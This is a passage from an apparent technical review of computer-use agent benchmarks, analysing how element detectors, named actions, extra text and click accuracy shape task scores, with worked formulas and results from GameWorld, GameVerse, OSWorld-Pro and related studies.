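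The answer key also makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. If the accessibility data omits a visible control, a correct box around that control counts as a false detection. If the data includes something hidden or out of date, failing to detect it counts as an error. I expect both happen, given the gaps described above, but Mu and colleagues' averages can't show how often.

The general models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores can't be used to judge current models. Newer detectors do modestly better on desktop software. *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ScreenParse, a set of 771,000 web screenshots with labels for nearly everything visible. In the paper's tests on the desktop part of ScreenSpot, which labels only the controls its instructions mention, OmniParser v2 had a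 recall of 0.48. The best detector trained on ScreenParse reached 0.59, so it still missed about two targets in five.

*DeskForge* (2026) compares detectors on GroundCUA, a set of hand-labelled screenshots from 87 desktop programs. OmniParser v2 had an F1 of 58.6% on a measure that allows several boxes to cover one control. The new DeskForge detector scored 3.6 points higher, and ScreenParse's scored about one point lower. OmniParser v2 scored 86.2% on a looser test that only checked whether the centre of a box landed on a control. Many of the controls it "missed" are therefore probably clickable, so its recall of 0.46 in Office underestimates what an agent could reach.

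### The ceiling from missed controls

Missed controls limit the score of any agent that can act only on listed items. If a task needs k different controls, and the detector lists each with probability r, independently of the others, then all of them are available with probability r^k. For three controls and the overall recall from GUI-360, this is

0.46³ ≈ 0.10

An agent that never made a bad decision would still fail nine tasks in ten. At the detector's recall of 0.22 on Excel, it would fail about 99 in 100. The detector would need a recall of about 0.97 to find all three controls 90% of the time.

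Real misses are correlated. A detector may find all the large, plainly labelled buttons and miss all the tiny icons. If it always found or missed the three controls together, all three would be available 46% of the time. Agents can sometimes work around a missing control with a keyboard shortcut or another menu, and some harnesses let them fall back on raw coordinates. Retrying helps less than it does under direct control, because a detector will usually return the same boxes for the same image.

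Android in the Wild contains an example of this limit. Rawles and colleagues recorded people doing tasks on Android phones, where they could tap or swipe anywhere. They then tested a language model, PaLM 2, which received a text list of the words and icons that software had detected on each screen and could tap only the items on that list. In 33% of the episodes in the standard test, the person had made at least one tap that matched no detected item, so the assisted agent could not copy it.

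The agent matched 39.6% of the recorded actions overall, and 58% of those that were possible for it. The difference is a rough measure of how much the tool contributed to the agent's failures. It is rough because the test compares each action with what one person did, and a different route through the app might have avoided an item the tool hadn't listed.

Lu and colleagues later ran GPT-4V with OmniParser on the same dataset, and it scored 57.7%. An earlier team had reported 53.0% for GPT-4V with an older icon detector and the same prompt format.

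### One agent with six sources of marks

The effect on whole tasks is clearest in *Windows AgentArena*. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested an agent called Navi on 154 tasks in Windows programs and changed the source of the numbered boxes on its screenshots. They used three sets of detection tools, each with and without accessibility data from Windows.

| Source of the boxes | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
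|---|---|---|
| Open-source detector and OCR | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| The same, with accessibility data | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Proprietary detectors and OCR | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| The same, with accessibility data | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| OmniParser | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| OmniParser, with accessibility data | 19.5% | 8.6% |

People completed 74.5% of the tasks. The models are now old and their absolute scores are of historical interest, but GPT-4V's success rate more than doubled between the worst set of tools and the best, from about 13 tasks to 30. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time.

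Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. GPT-4V's gain from adding accessibility data to OmniParser could arise by chance roughly one time in ten, and GPT-4o's score fell by about one task with the same addition. The results are much stronger evidence that tools matter than they are for any ranking of the tools.

Bonatti and colleagues often saw the agent choose the wrong element because the boxes had imprecise edges. They also describe an error that the boxes did not cause, in which the agent wrote that it would move to the colour red but gave the number 59, which belonged to yellow. With numbered boxes, the agent must also match the element it chooses to a number, and a crowded screen may have hundreds of numbers.

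### When the tools give away part of the answer

Tools can also raise a score in ways that wouldn't carry over to other software. StarBench, for example, tuned its detector to the test's own screens using labelled images of battles. This is reasonable for studying decisions in that game, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the same agent would do in a program for which nobody had labelled any images.

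Gurbuz and colleagues' results show how much a detector can gain from being tested on screens like those it was trained on. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 by how closely the total area covered by their boxes overlapped the area covered by the true boxes. Training OmniParser v2 on ScreenParse's web pages raised its score from 0.27 to 0.50 on other ScreenParse pages, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 on GroundCUA's desktop programs. Their own compact model, ScreenVLM, scored 0.61 on the web pages and 0.25 on the desktop programs, below the 0.36 that OmniParser v2 scored there without the extra training.

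A list can also help too much by leaving out wrong answers. Lu and colleagues compared OmniParser with earlier agents on Mind2Web, a test built from recorded tasks on websites. Those earlier agents chose from 50 elements that another model, trained on Mind2Web's own training tasks, had selected as most relevant to the user's request. On a page with 1,000 elements, a blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% if the guess is limited to 50 elements that include the correct one. The selection also removes most of the tempting wrong choices.

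The filter has therefore made part of the decision. It can also make the task impossible by dropping the right element, a risk that *Tactile* notes for any shortened list. The format of the list also affects accuracy. On one group of Mind2Web tasks, GPT-4V got 40.2% of steps right when it received the selected elements as text choices and 20.3% when it received them as numbered boxes.

Sometimes the choice of test questions hides the detector's mistakes. To see whether icon descriptions help, Lu and colleagues wrote 112 tasks in which GPT-4V had to give the number of a described control. The descriptions raised its accuracy from 70.5% to 93.8%, but Lu and colleagues made sure that every task referred to a control that the detector, OmniParser, had already found. If OmniParser had found only 46% of the targets, and GPT-4V had identified those with the same 93.8% accuracy, the score would have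 been about 43% (0.46 × 0.938).

GUI-360 has a similar bias in its test of predicting an agent's next action. The agent that recorded the tasks located controls through accessibility data, and the benchmark keeps only the tasks the agent completed, about 26% of those it tried. Tasks that depended on a control missing from that data were more likely to be excluded. In the assisted version of the test, models choose from the same accessibility data used to make the answer key, so their options include the correct control by design.

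## How do misplaced clicks distort a task score?

Misplaced clicks can make a good planner score below a poor one, because a long task gives an agent many chances to miss. An agent that lands 95% of its clicks has only about a one-in-five chance of making 30 clicks without a miss. The effect on the score depends heavily on whether the agent notices a miss and tries again. The best agents of 2026 seem to recover from most of their misses, so they probably fail few tasks because of misplaced clicks. Misses can still ruin a weaker model's score, and a harness that converts coordinates wrongly can do the same to any model.

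### A simple model

Suppose an agent finds a workable plan for a task with probability q. The plan takes n clicks, and each click lands with probability p. If a single miss ruins the task, the agent's success rate is roughly

S ≈ q × p^n

Here q is the success rate the agent would have if every click landed, which is what a tester hopes to measure with named actions. The click factor, p^n, is the chance that all n clicks land. With p = 0.95 and n = 30, the click factor is 0.95^30 ≈ 0.21, so even an agent that planned perfectly would fail almost four tasks in five.

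That is the harshest case. Suppose instead that misses do no harm, and that the agent notices every miss and retries the click once. A click now fails only if both attempts miss, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The click factor rises to 0.9975^30 ≈ 0.93.

Most agents fall somewhere between these cases. If r is the share of misses that are harmless and that the agent notices, each click eventually succeeds with probability

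p + (1 − p) × r × p

With r = 0.5, this is about 0.974, and the click factor over 30 clicks is 0.45. Recovery can therefore move the score from 0.21 to 0.93 with no change in the agent's aim or planning.

In this model, misplaced clicks can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented agents attempt a task of 20 clicks. Agent A plans well (q = 0.9) and lands 93% of its clicks, while Agent B plans worse (q = 0.6) but lands 98%.

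| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes every click land | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Direct control, one miss ruins the task | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Direct control, every miss noticed, harmless and retried once | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Without retries, the worse planner scores almost twice as high. Allowing a single retry puts the better planner back ahead. The ranking also depends on task length. Without retries, A leads on tasks of up to seven clicks and B leads on longer ones, so a benchmark of short tasks could rank the two agents differently from a benchmark of long ones.

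### Where the model fails

The formula treats every click as equally hard, which is unrealistic. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) placed the same kinds of target at different positions on a screen and found that accuracy can drop sharply in some regions, even when the target is easy to see.

This kind of variation can change the score a great deal, even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose an agent's clicks are 100% accurate in half of its tasks and 90% accurate in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but over 30 clicks its click factor is about 0.52, because the errors are concentrated in tasks it would mostly fail anyway. If every task instead had 15 certain clicks and 15 clicks at 90%, the factor would be back to 0.21.

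Retries also help less than the formula suggests, because misses tend to repeat and agents often fail to notice that a click did nothing. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 public runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36 of the 122 cases in which the agent was actually at fault.

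Some agents can't check each click, because they send several actions at once. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that batches more than 40% of its outputs in computer-use tasks. The harness runs each batch in order, and the agent doesn't look at a new screenshot between actions. If the agent batches a click on a text field with the typing that follows, and the click misses, the text may go into whichever field was active before.

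Finally, q, p and n affect one another. An agent that knows keyboard shortcuts can choose a plan with fewer clicks. The contents of the prompt can affect how accurately an agent clicks. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.4-mini screenshots from earlier, similar tasks as a memory aid. The screenshots reduced its misunderstandings of the task and the screen, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

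### Testing aim by itself

Researchers usually test grounding by giving the model a single screenshot and an instruction such as "save the file", and the model returns a point. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct if the point falls inside the box that annotators drew around the target. The score, called point-in-box accuracy, is the share of correct answers.

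Suppose a Save button covers the pixels from 260 to 340 across and from 525 to 555 down. A click at (335, 550) hits the button, though close to the corner. A click at (345, 540) misses by five pixels and counts the same as a click on the far side of the screen.

The standard hard test is ScreenSpot Pro, which has more than 1,500 tasks in professional software and screenshots of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels. Scores on it have risen quickly. In May 2025, *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, and none exceeded 48%. Qwen-UI-Agent reached 76.6% in July 2026, or 81.5% when it looked again at an enlarged part of the screenshot before answering. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with similar repeated cropping. GPT-6 Astra had reached 93.17% by September 2026, according to *GroundAnything* (2026).

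*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested finer movements, such as grabbing the thin line between two spreadsheet rows or placing the cursor between two letters. Its 1,500 tasks use screenshots of 1024 by 768 pixels and are divided equally among spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional programs. The table gives success rates for three leading general models and UI-Venus-2-9B, a small model specialised for grounding.

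| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional programs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

The general models almost never missed an ordinary spreadsheet cell, but Fable 5 hit only 78.1% of the handles for resizing rows. In the text tasks, it found 90.2% of words but 64.7% of cursor positions. None of the leading models reached 50% when placing the cursor directly before, after or between words. In the professional programs, icons made up 38% of the targets but 57.3% of the failures.

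Part of the text score doesn't measure clicking. In 134 of the 500 text tasks, the model had to draw a tight box around a passage. Most of the specialist models can only return a point, so they scored zero on those tasks however accurately they could click.

A model can also do well on one fixed set of screenshots and badly on slightly different ones. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) took 390 steps from web tasks and varied the page and the instruction separately. When the instruction identified the target by its position relative to something else, as in "click the button above X", the scores of three small grounding models fell by 27 to 56 percentage points. Shrinking the page to 70%, an ordinary browser setting, lowered them by 3 to 8 points.

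Averages hid some of the instability. Changing the page's styling and the order of its buttons moved the average accuracy of one model, GTA1-7B, by only 0.3 points on relative instructions, but reversed the result on 21.5% of the samples. All three models have seven billion parameters and share an older base model, so the size of these losses may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. The instability is still a reason to doubt that testing each target on one screenshot can show how reliably a model will click it.

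### Why these scores don't give p in a live task

Using a grounding score as p in the formula gives absurdly low task scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.1% on PointerBench. If it landed the same share of its clicks in a live task, and any miss made the task fail, it would complete only 1.5% of tasks that needed 20 clicks.

Opus 5's results on long desktop tasks are far better than that. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 tasks into 2,814 smaller goals and used an AI judge to decide which ones an agent had achieved. Opus 5 achieved every feasible goal in 75.7% of the tasks, with an average of 76 steps per task. If 20 of those steps were clicks that had to hit their targets, Opus 5 must have hit at least 98.6% of them, counting retries.

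One reason for the gap is that benchmark designers choose difficult targets. Ordinary tasks involve large, familiar buttons more often than row handles or gaps between letters. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for UGround, an early grounding model that struggled with unusual icons in ScreenSpot but performed well in phone and desktop tasks, where such icons were rare.

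Single-screenshot tests also fail to separate aim from knowledge. To find the button that rotates a PDF, a model has to know that a curved arrow means "rotate". Accuracy generally rose when Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote the instructions in their own grounding test to describe the target's appearance. The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) analysed errors on ScreenSpot Pro and attributed more than half of them to planning, such as looking for the wrong control. Many misses on that test would therefore count as planning failures in a live task, and belong to q rather than p.

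Live tasks are harder in one respect, because the target may not be on the screen. A menu might cover it, or the page might still be loading. The agent should then wait or look elsewhere, but Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) warn in *T2T Technical Report* that grounding models may give coordinates anyway, based on where such a control usually sits. In the 2025 test by Xie, Deng and colleagues, 54 of the 564 instructions asked for something that wasn't there. Most of the models specialised in computer use never refused these instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of all the models, refusing 38.9% of them.

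### When the harness moves the click

Rescaled screenshots are one way for a harness to misplace an accurate click, and a mismatch in number format is another. Some models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the answer (900, 900) then means

(900/1000 × 1920, 900/1000 × 1080) = (1728, 972)

If the harness reads the answer as pixels, it clicks at (900, 900), which is 828 pixels too far left and 72 too high. The error shrinks towards the top-left corner. An answer of (50, 50) means pixel (96, 54), so that click lands only 46 pixels too far left and 4 too high. A few clicks on large controls near that corner will still work, and the failures may look like poor aim by the model rather than a fault in the harness.

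Sacco and colleagues told all the models to answer in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max mostly used the 0 to 1000 scale. Gemini's official score was 3.1%, and Qwen's was 2.8%. When they converted the answers to pixels, Gemini's score rose to 78.1% and Qwen's to 55.4%. This moved Gemini from near the bottom of the ranking to slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol.

The official scores still have some meaning, because the models failed to follow an instruction, and a developer who relied on that prompt would have seen most of the clicks land in the wrong place. But the error was in the number format, which a few lines of code could correct. Converting the answers gives a much better estimate of how accurately the models can click.

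A coordinate fault is worth ruling out whenever a capable model clicks very badly. In OSWorld-Pro, only 39.0% of the clicks by MiniMax M3, a large open-weight model, made progress towards a goal. In one example, it tried to close a window and missed the X. The same model had scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, which would be hard if it couldn't click. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer and use less familiar versions of Linux, so the difference may be real, but a coordinate fault would produce much the same result.

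### Labelling failed runs

Researchers can find out how many failures come from bad aim by reading failed runs and labeling what went wrong. Gou and colleagues examined 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks, judging what the agent intended from its written description of the target. Planning errors, such as describing the wrong target, were the main cause of failure on all three.

Choi and colleagues had an AI judge label runs by GPT-5.4-mini, using four categories that could overlap:

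- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstood the task or the next step.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** it misread the screen, for example by thinking that a menu was open.
- **Hidden operation blindness:** it failed to find a command that wasn't visible, such as one inside a menu.
- **Grounding error:** it intended the right target but missed.

On OSWorld, grounding errors were the least common type of error, at 27.5%, compared with 82.6% for cognitive failures. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small targets, grounding errors were the most common, at 70.0%. These percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 316 on OSWorld and 50 on WebForge, so they are probably shares of all tasks. If the judge labelled only failed runs, the percentage of failures with grounding errors would be even higher.

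Dong and colleagues found far fewer grounding errors. They gave each of their 122 genuine failures a single main cause, the earliest one that made the run fail. Only nine (7.4%) were grounding errors, even under a broader definition that included choosing the wrong control. Execution problems as a whole, which also included badly formed commands and lost information, accounted for 13.9%.

The nine cases may be an undercount. An agent that misses a button, sees no change and clicks the same spot again has made a grounding error and failed to notice it. Labellers could easily have put such a run among the 36 cases of unnoticed repetition. If all 36 had begun with a missed click, the grounding share would be 37%. That figure is certainly too high, but the true share could be well above 7.4%.

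OSWorld-Pro uses a judge to decide whether each step moved the agent closer to a goal, so it doesn't need to choose one cause per run. This gives a success rate for each type of action. The share of click steps that made progress was 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.9% for Kimi K3. These rates aren't p either, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also makes no progress.

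The most informative comparison in those results is between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The share of clicks that made progress rose from 86.3% to 92.5%, and the share for drags and pointer movements rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. The share of tasks completed rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%, but the average number of steps fell from 98.8 to 67.1. Other things changed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better aim. The results are consistent with an agent that was already recovering from most of its misses, so that better clicking mainly saved time.

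### How far to trust the labels

Labelling a failure as a grounding error depends on knowing what the agent meant to click. Choi and colleagues counted a grounding error only when the agent's written reasoning identified the correct target. If an agent writes "click Save" and clicks a gear icon, the judge will call it a grounding error, although the agent may have mistaken the gear for the save icon. If it writes only "click the icon", or writes nothing, the judge has no basis for that label and will probably record a planning or perception error instead. A model that explains its actions less will therefore seem to make fewer grounding errors.

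The labellers also disagree with one another. Dong and colleagues used two AI judges and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' kappa was 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine, but only 0.41 on its cause. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the AI judges had disagreed. Both groups agreed poorly with both AI judges on whether the failure was genuine, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.32, partly because this set contained so many hard cases.

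AI judges may also find mistakes too readily. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave judges 47 failed agent runs mixed with 10 successful ones. Judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, while one human annotator flagged none of them and the other flagged one. In OSWorld-Pro, the best AI judge came close to human accuracy on whether a goal was complete. The click rates depend instead on judging whether a step made progress, where the same judge scored 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for people.

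People also have trouble diagnosing click failures, because the same symptom can have several causes. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers label the first mistake that seriously reduces the chance of success, and one of the categories is a click that doesn't change the page. The agent may have missed the button, or hit one that was disabled or slow to respond.

### Failures that never happened

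Some failures aren't the agent's fault. Of the 150 failed runs that Dong and colleagues reviewed, 23 (15.3%) had received the wrong verdict. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the checking script rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another required a web search, but the agent met an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on the next.

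The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the rate of wrong verdicts runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate also varied between benchmarks, with wrong verdicts in 10 of 57 runs on OSWorld and none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. *VeriCUA* (2026) also found wrong verdicts on OSWorld. Its AI checker passed 28 runs that the official script had failed, and the script was wrong in about 18 of them.

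Suppose an agent has an official score of 40 out of 100, and its failures were misjudged at the rates Dong and colleagues found. About 6.4 of its 60 failures would really be successes, and 2.8 of the tasks would be impossible. Its true success rate on the possible tasks would be 46.4/97.2, or about 48%. This calculation ignores failures that the script wrongly passed, which Dong and colleagues did not study.

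Faulty scripts can also shrink the measured gap between direct control and tool assistance. A script can wrongly reject only a task that the agent completed, so it takes more points from whichever regime works better. If a script rejects one correct result in ten, true scores of 80% and 20% become 72% and 18%, and the gap falls from 60 points to 54.

### Replacing the grounding model

Another way to isolate the effect of misplaced clicks is to keep the planner and change the part of the agent that chooses where to click. Xie, Deng and colleagues did this with Jedi, a family of grounding models trained on four million examples. At each step, GPT-4o wrote a short instruction, such as "click the Save button", and Jedi turned it into coordinates.

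GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the tasks on OSWorld. With the larger Jedi model, it completed 22.7% in runs of up to 15 steps and 27.0% in runs of up to 100. On Windows Agent Arena, adding Jedi raised its score from 9.4% to as much as 33.7%. GPT-4o was the planner throughout, so the comparison doesn't depend on guessing what the agent intended.

The gain may not come entirely from more accurate clicks. Jedi's training taught it what icons do as well as where they are, so it could sometimes make up for a vague instruction from GPT-4o. The extra steps also helped. A cleaner comparison uses the same planner and the same 15-step limit with two grounding models. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with the older Aguvis-72B and 22.7% with Jedi.

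Changing the grounding model made much less difference in a stronger agent. *Surfer 2* (2025) tested three grounding models in one agent on OSWorld, with scores of 56.9%, 58.4% and 60.1%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about a dozen tasks and could be partly chance.

### Why the estimates disagree

The Jedi result seems to show that grounding is the main obstacle, and *MMBench-GUI* (2025) reached the same conclusion from its own tests with replacement grounding models. Gou et al. and Dong et al. found that most failures have other causes, though both findings can be true of the same agent.

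Suppose GPT-4o has a workable plan for 30% of tasks, and all its clicks land on their targets in one-sixth of those tasks. It then completes 0.30 × 1/6 = 5% of all tasks. If a better grounding model raises the one-sixth to 90%, the score rises about fivefold, to 27%, with no change in planning. These numbers are invented to fit the Jedi results. The agent now fails 73% of tasks, 70% because it has no workable plan and 3% because of misplaced clicks. Someone who labelled these failures would correctly conclude that planning was now the main problem.

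Replacing the grounding model measures how much an agent gains from clicking more accurately, which depends on how inaccurate it was before. GPT-4o had a lot to gain, since it found only 18.3% of the targets on the original, easier ScreenSpot in tests by Gou and colleagues. Labelling shows which problems remain at the agent's current clicking accuracy.

The labelling rules also strongly affect the share of failures blamed on clicks. Before the change, the invented agent fails 95% of its tasks. In 25% of all tasks, its plan is good and only its clicks fail, which accounts for 26% of the failures. But many of the runs with bad plans would contain missed clicks too. If plans and clicks fail independently, 88% of all failures include at least one miss. A labeller will therefore report 26% if they count only failures that better aim would have prevented, or 88% if they count every failed run with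 a miss.

Choi and colleagues allowed several labels per run, while Dong and colleagues allowed only one, which probably explains part of the gap between 27.5% and 7.4%. The agents and tasks also differed. Choi and colleagues' results range from 27.5% to 70.0% for the same model on two benchmarks, so no single percentage can describe how much grounding matters for computer-use agents in general.

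## Which part of the help matters, the named actions or the extra information?

Which part matters more depends on why the agent is failing. Named actions help a lot in games where the agent would otherwise have to click or drag accurately, but hardly at all in games that it plays with a few keys. Extra text more than doubled some models' scores on desktop tasks and did not help other models. The two kinds of help are hard to separate because a text description of a screen often includes the positions of the controls, which helps with clicking as well as reading.

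### Four conditions instead of two

A test that compares direct control with full assistance changes what the agent sees and how it acts at the same time. Separating the two takes four conditions. The agent sees either pixels alone or pixels with text, and it acts either through coordinates and keys or through named actions. Here is an invented set of success rates, in percent:

| | Coordinates and keys | Named actions |
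|---|---|---|
| Pixels alone | 10 | 25 |
| Pixels and text | 20 | 70 |

Named actions alone raise the score by 25 − 10 = 15 points, and text alone raises it by 20 − 10 = 10. If the two effects simply added up, an agent with both kinds of help would score 35. It scores 70, and the extra 35 points are the interaction:

interaction = 70 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 35

A positive interaction means each kind of help helps more when the agent also has the other. In this example, named actions add 15 points without the text and 50 with it, so their effect has no single value. A negative interaction means the two kinds of help overlap, so an agent that has one gains less from the other.

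Some interaction is expected when a task requires both good reading and good aim, because the chances of success multiply. Named actions alone multiply the invented score by 2.5 and text alone doubles it, so together they would give 10 × 2.5 × 2 = 50, and only the last 20 points of the combined score exceed that.

StarBench covers three of the four conditions, leaving out clicks with text. GPT-4o-mini won 0 of 40 boss fights with pixels and clicks, 13 with named actions, and 36 with named actions and text. Text therefore added 23 wins when the model had named actions. Text helps more with named actions than with clicks unless it would have added at least 23 wins with clicks too, which seems unlikely for a model that never won a fight by clicking.

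Other researchers have tested one kind of help at a time. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how the agent acts and kept its view of the screen the same. *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues) added text to the agent's input and kept its coordinate-based actions. *SCIENCEBOARD* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated that comparison with newer models on scientific software.

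### Named actions in games played with keys

GameWorld, from April 2026, has 170 tasks, five for each of 34 browser games. The games include *2048*, *Tetris*, *Pac-Man*, *Flappy Bird* and a copy of *Minecraft*. The agent gets a screenshot, chooses one action, and gets the next screenshot, for up to 100 actions per task. The game pauses while the model chooses an action, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage.

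Under direct control, the agent sends keypresses and mouse events. With named actions, it picks from a list such as "wait" and "jump", and a parser turns each choice into a keypress or mouse event. The parser always translates a given choice the same way, so it adds no randomness.

The main measure is progress. For each task, software reads a relevant number from inside the game, such as coins or distance, and computes

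progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The progress score always stays between 0 and 1. If a task asks for ten coins and the agent starts with none and gets four, its progress is 0.4. An agent that dies can start again with whatever remains of its 100 actions, and it keeps its best score.

Ouyang and colleagues tested five models both ways. The table shows the average percent progress for all 34 games and for the seven puzzle games.

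| Model | All games, direct | All games, named | Puzzles, direct | Puzzles, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 39.1 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 52.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 26.1 |

Across all games, two models did slightly better with named actions and three did slightly worse. On average, scores rose by 0.2 points.

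Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of the two smaller Qwen models in each regime, which gives an idea of how much of this is chance. The standard deviation of the overall score between runs was 0.5 to 1.1 points. If both of a model's scores vary by 1.1, the difference between two single runs will often reach 2 points by chance, and occasionally 3. By that standard, none of the five gaps is distinguishable from zero. The largest, 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-Plus, would be borderline if that model varied as little as Qwen3-VL-235B.

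The averages over ten runs are much more precise. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 30.9 under direct control and 30.7 with named actions, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 30.4 and 30.1. The 95% interval for the effect of named actions is about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the smaller model and −0.9 to +0.3 for the larger. For these two models on these tasks, named actions added at most about one point.

The agents still had plenty of room to improve, so a lack of it does not explain this. With the same limit of 100 actions, a person new to the games reached 64.1% progress and a practised player reached 82.6%.

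The most likely explanation is that few of the games require aiming. In 31 of the 34 games, the legal actions for direct control include no mouse actions. In *Chrome Dino*, where the player makes a running dinosaur jump over obstacles, the direct-control agent presses the spacebar and the other agent chooses "jump". The prompt for direct control also states what each key does, so in most games the agent doesn't have to discover the controls, and named actions only replace a short list of keys with a short list of names.

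Of the three games that use the mouse, only *Minesweeper* makes the agent find the right place to click among many. With named actions, the agent can answer with a cell such as "c4", and the parser supplies the coordinates. *Tetris* uses the mouse only as an optional way to start or retry, and in the *Minecraft* copy the player aims by turning the camera and then clicks at the centre of the screen.

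*Minesweeper* is one of GameWorld's 34 games, so if named actions raised progress in it from 0 to 100% and changed nothing else, the overall score would rise by only 100/34 ≈ 2.9 points. Even a large benefit from help with clicking would therefore barely show in the overall score.

*Minesweeper* has more weight in the puzzle scores, where it is one of seven games. Claude's puzzle score rose by 7.7 points, the most of the five models, and a 54-point rise in *Minesweeper* alone would be enough to produce that. But group scores also change a lot when clicking can't be the reason. When Qwen3-VL-30B switched to named actions, its progress fell by 6.5 points in the arcade games and rose by 4.6 in the platform games, though all of these games use only keys. In the puzzles, Seed-1.8 lost 3.3 points, and the five models gained an average of 2.0, which is weak evidence for any effect.

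Small differences between the two lists of actions may also have affected some scores. In *GeoDash*, where a character runs forward and must jump over spikes, the prompt for direct control lists only the spacebar, while the named list includes "wait" as well as "jump". In *Breakout*, the direct-control agent has a key for launching the ball, but the named list has no launch action.

In many of these games the hard part is choosing when to act. Two successive screenshots of *Flappy Bird* can look almost identical even though the agent should flap at one and wait at the other. An agent that can choose "flap" from a list still has to choose it at the right time. Both groups of agents did poorly on *Breakout*, *Core Ball* and *Stack*, three games that Ouyang and colleagues selected to test basic control and timing.

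Even in a game played with keys, named actions may make the agent's history easier to read. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues varied how many past steps Qwen3-VL-235B could see. With no history, it scored 30.3 under direct control and 30.0 with named actions. With two past steps, the scores were 28.7 and 30.6. A model probably gets more information from a record of "jump, wait, jump" than from a record of low-level tool calls, but the 1.9-point gap is between single runs and could be partly chance.

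### Named actions when the agent has to click or drag

GameVerse includes four games in which named actions made a much larger difference. *Tic-Tac-Toe* requires a click on one of nine squares, and *Angry Birds* has the player launch birds from a slingshot at a structure. In *Slay the Spire*, the player fights with a hand of cards, and in *Plants vs. Zombies* the player places plants on a lawn to hold off attackers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran four models in both ways. These are the models' average scores out of 100:

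| Game | Direct control | Named actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 72.5 | 78.1 | 5.6 |
| Angry Birds | 19.0 | 49.1 | 30.1 |
| Slay the Spire | 5.0 | 21.6 | 16.6 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 37.5 | 53.1 | 15.6 |
| Average | 33.5 | 50.5 | 17.0 |

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The gaps may be larger or smaller for newer models, but the differences between games are informative.

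In *Tic-Tac-Toe*, the prompt for named actions asks for "A1, B2, C3" in place of a click and is otherwise the same as the prompt for direct control. Aiming is easy under direct control because the squares are large and the prompt gives, as an example, the pixel position of one of them, (375, 250) for the middle square on the right. Models still missed sometimes. One correctly decided to block its opponent at C2 but clicked C3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 under direct control, so better aim could add at most ten points to its score.

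Small errors matter much more in *Angry Birds*, because a slight change in where the player pulls the slingshot changes the bird's whole path. Named actions raised all four models' scores, by 18 to 36 points. Part of this gain required no skill, since a policy that picked actions at random scored 0 under direct control and 7.4 with named actions. Subtracting those 7.4 points still leaves an average gain of more than 20 points.

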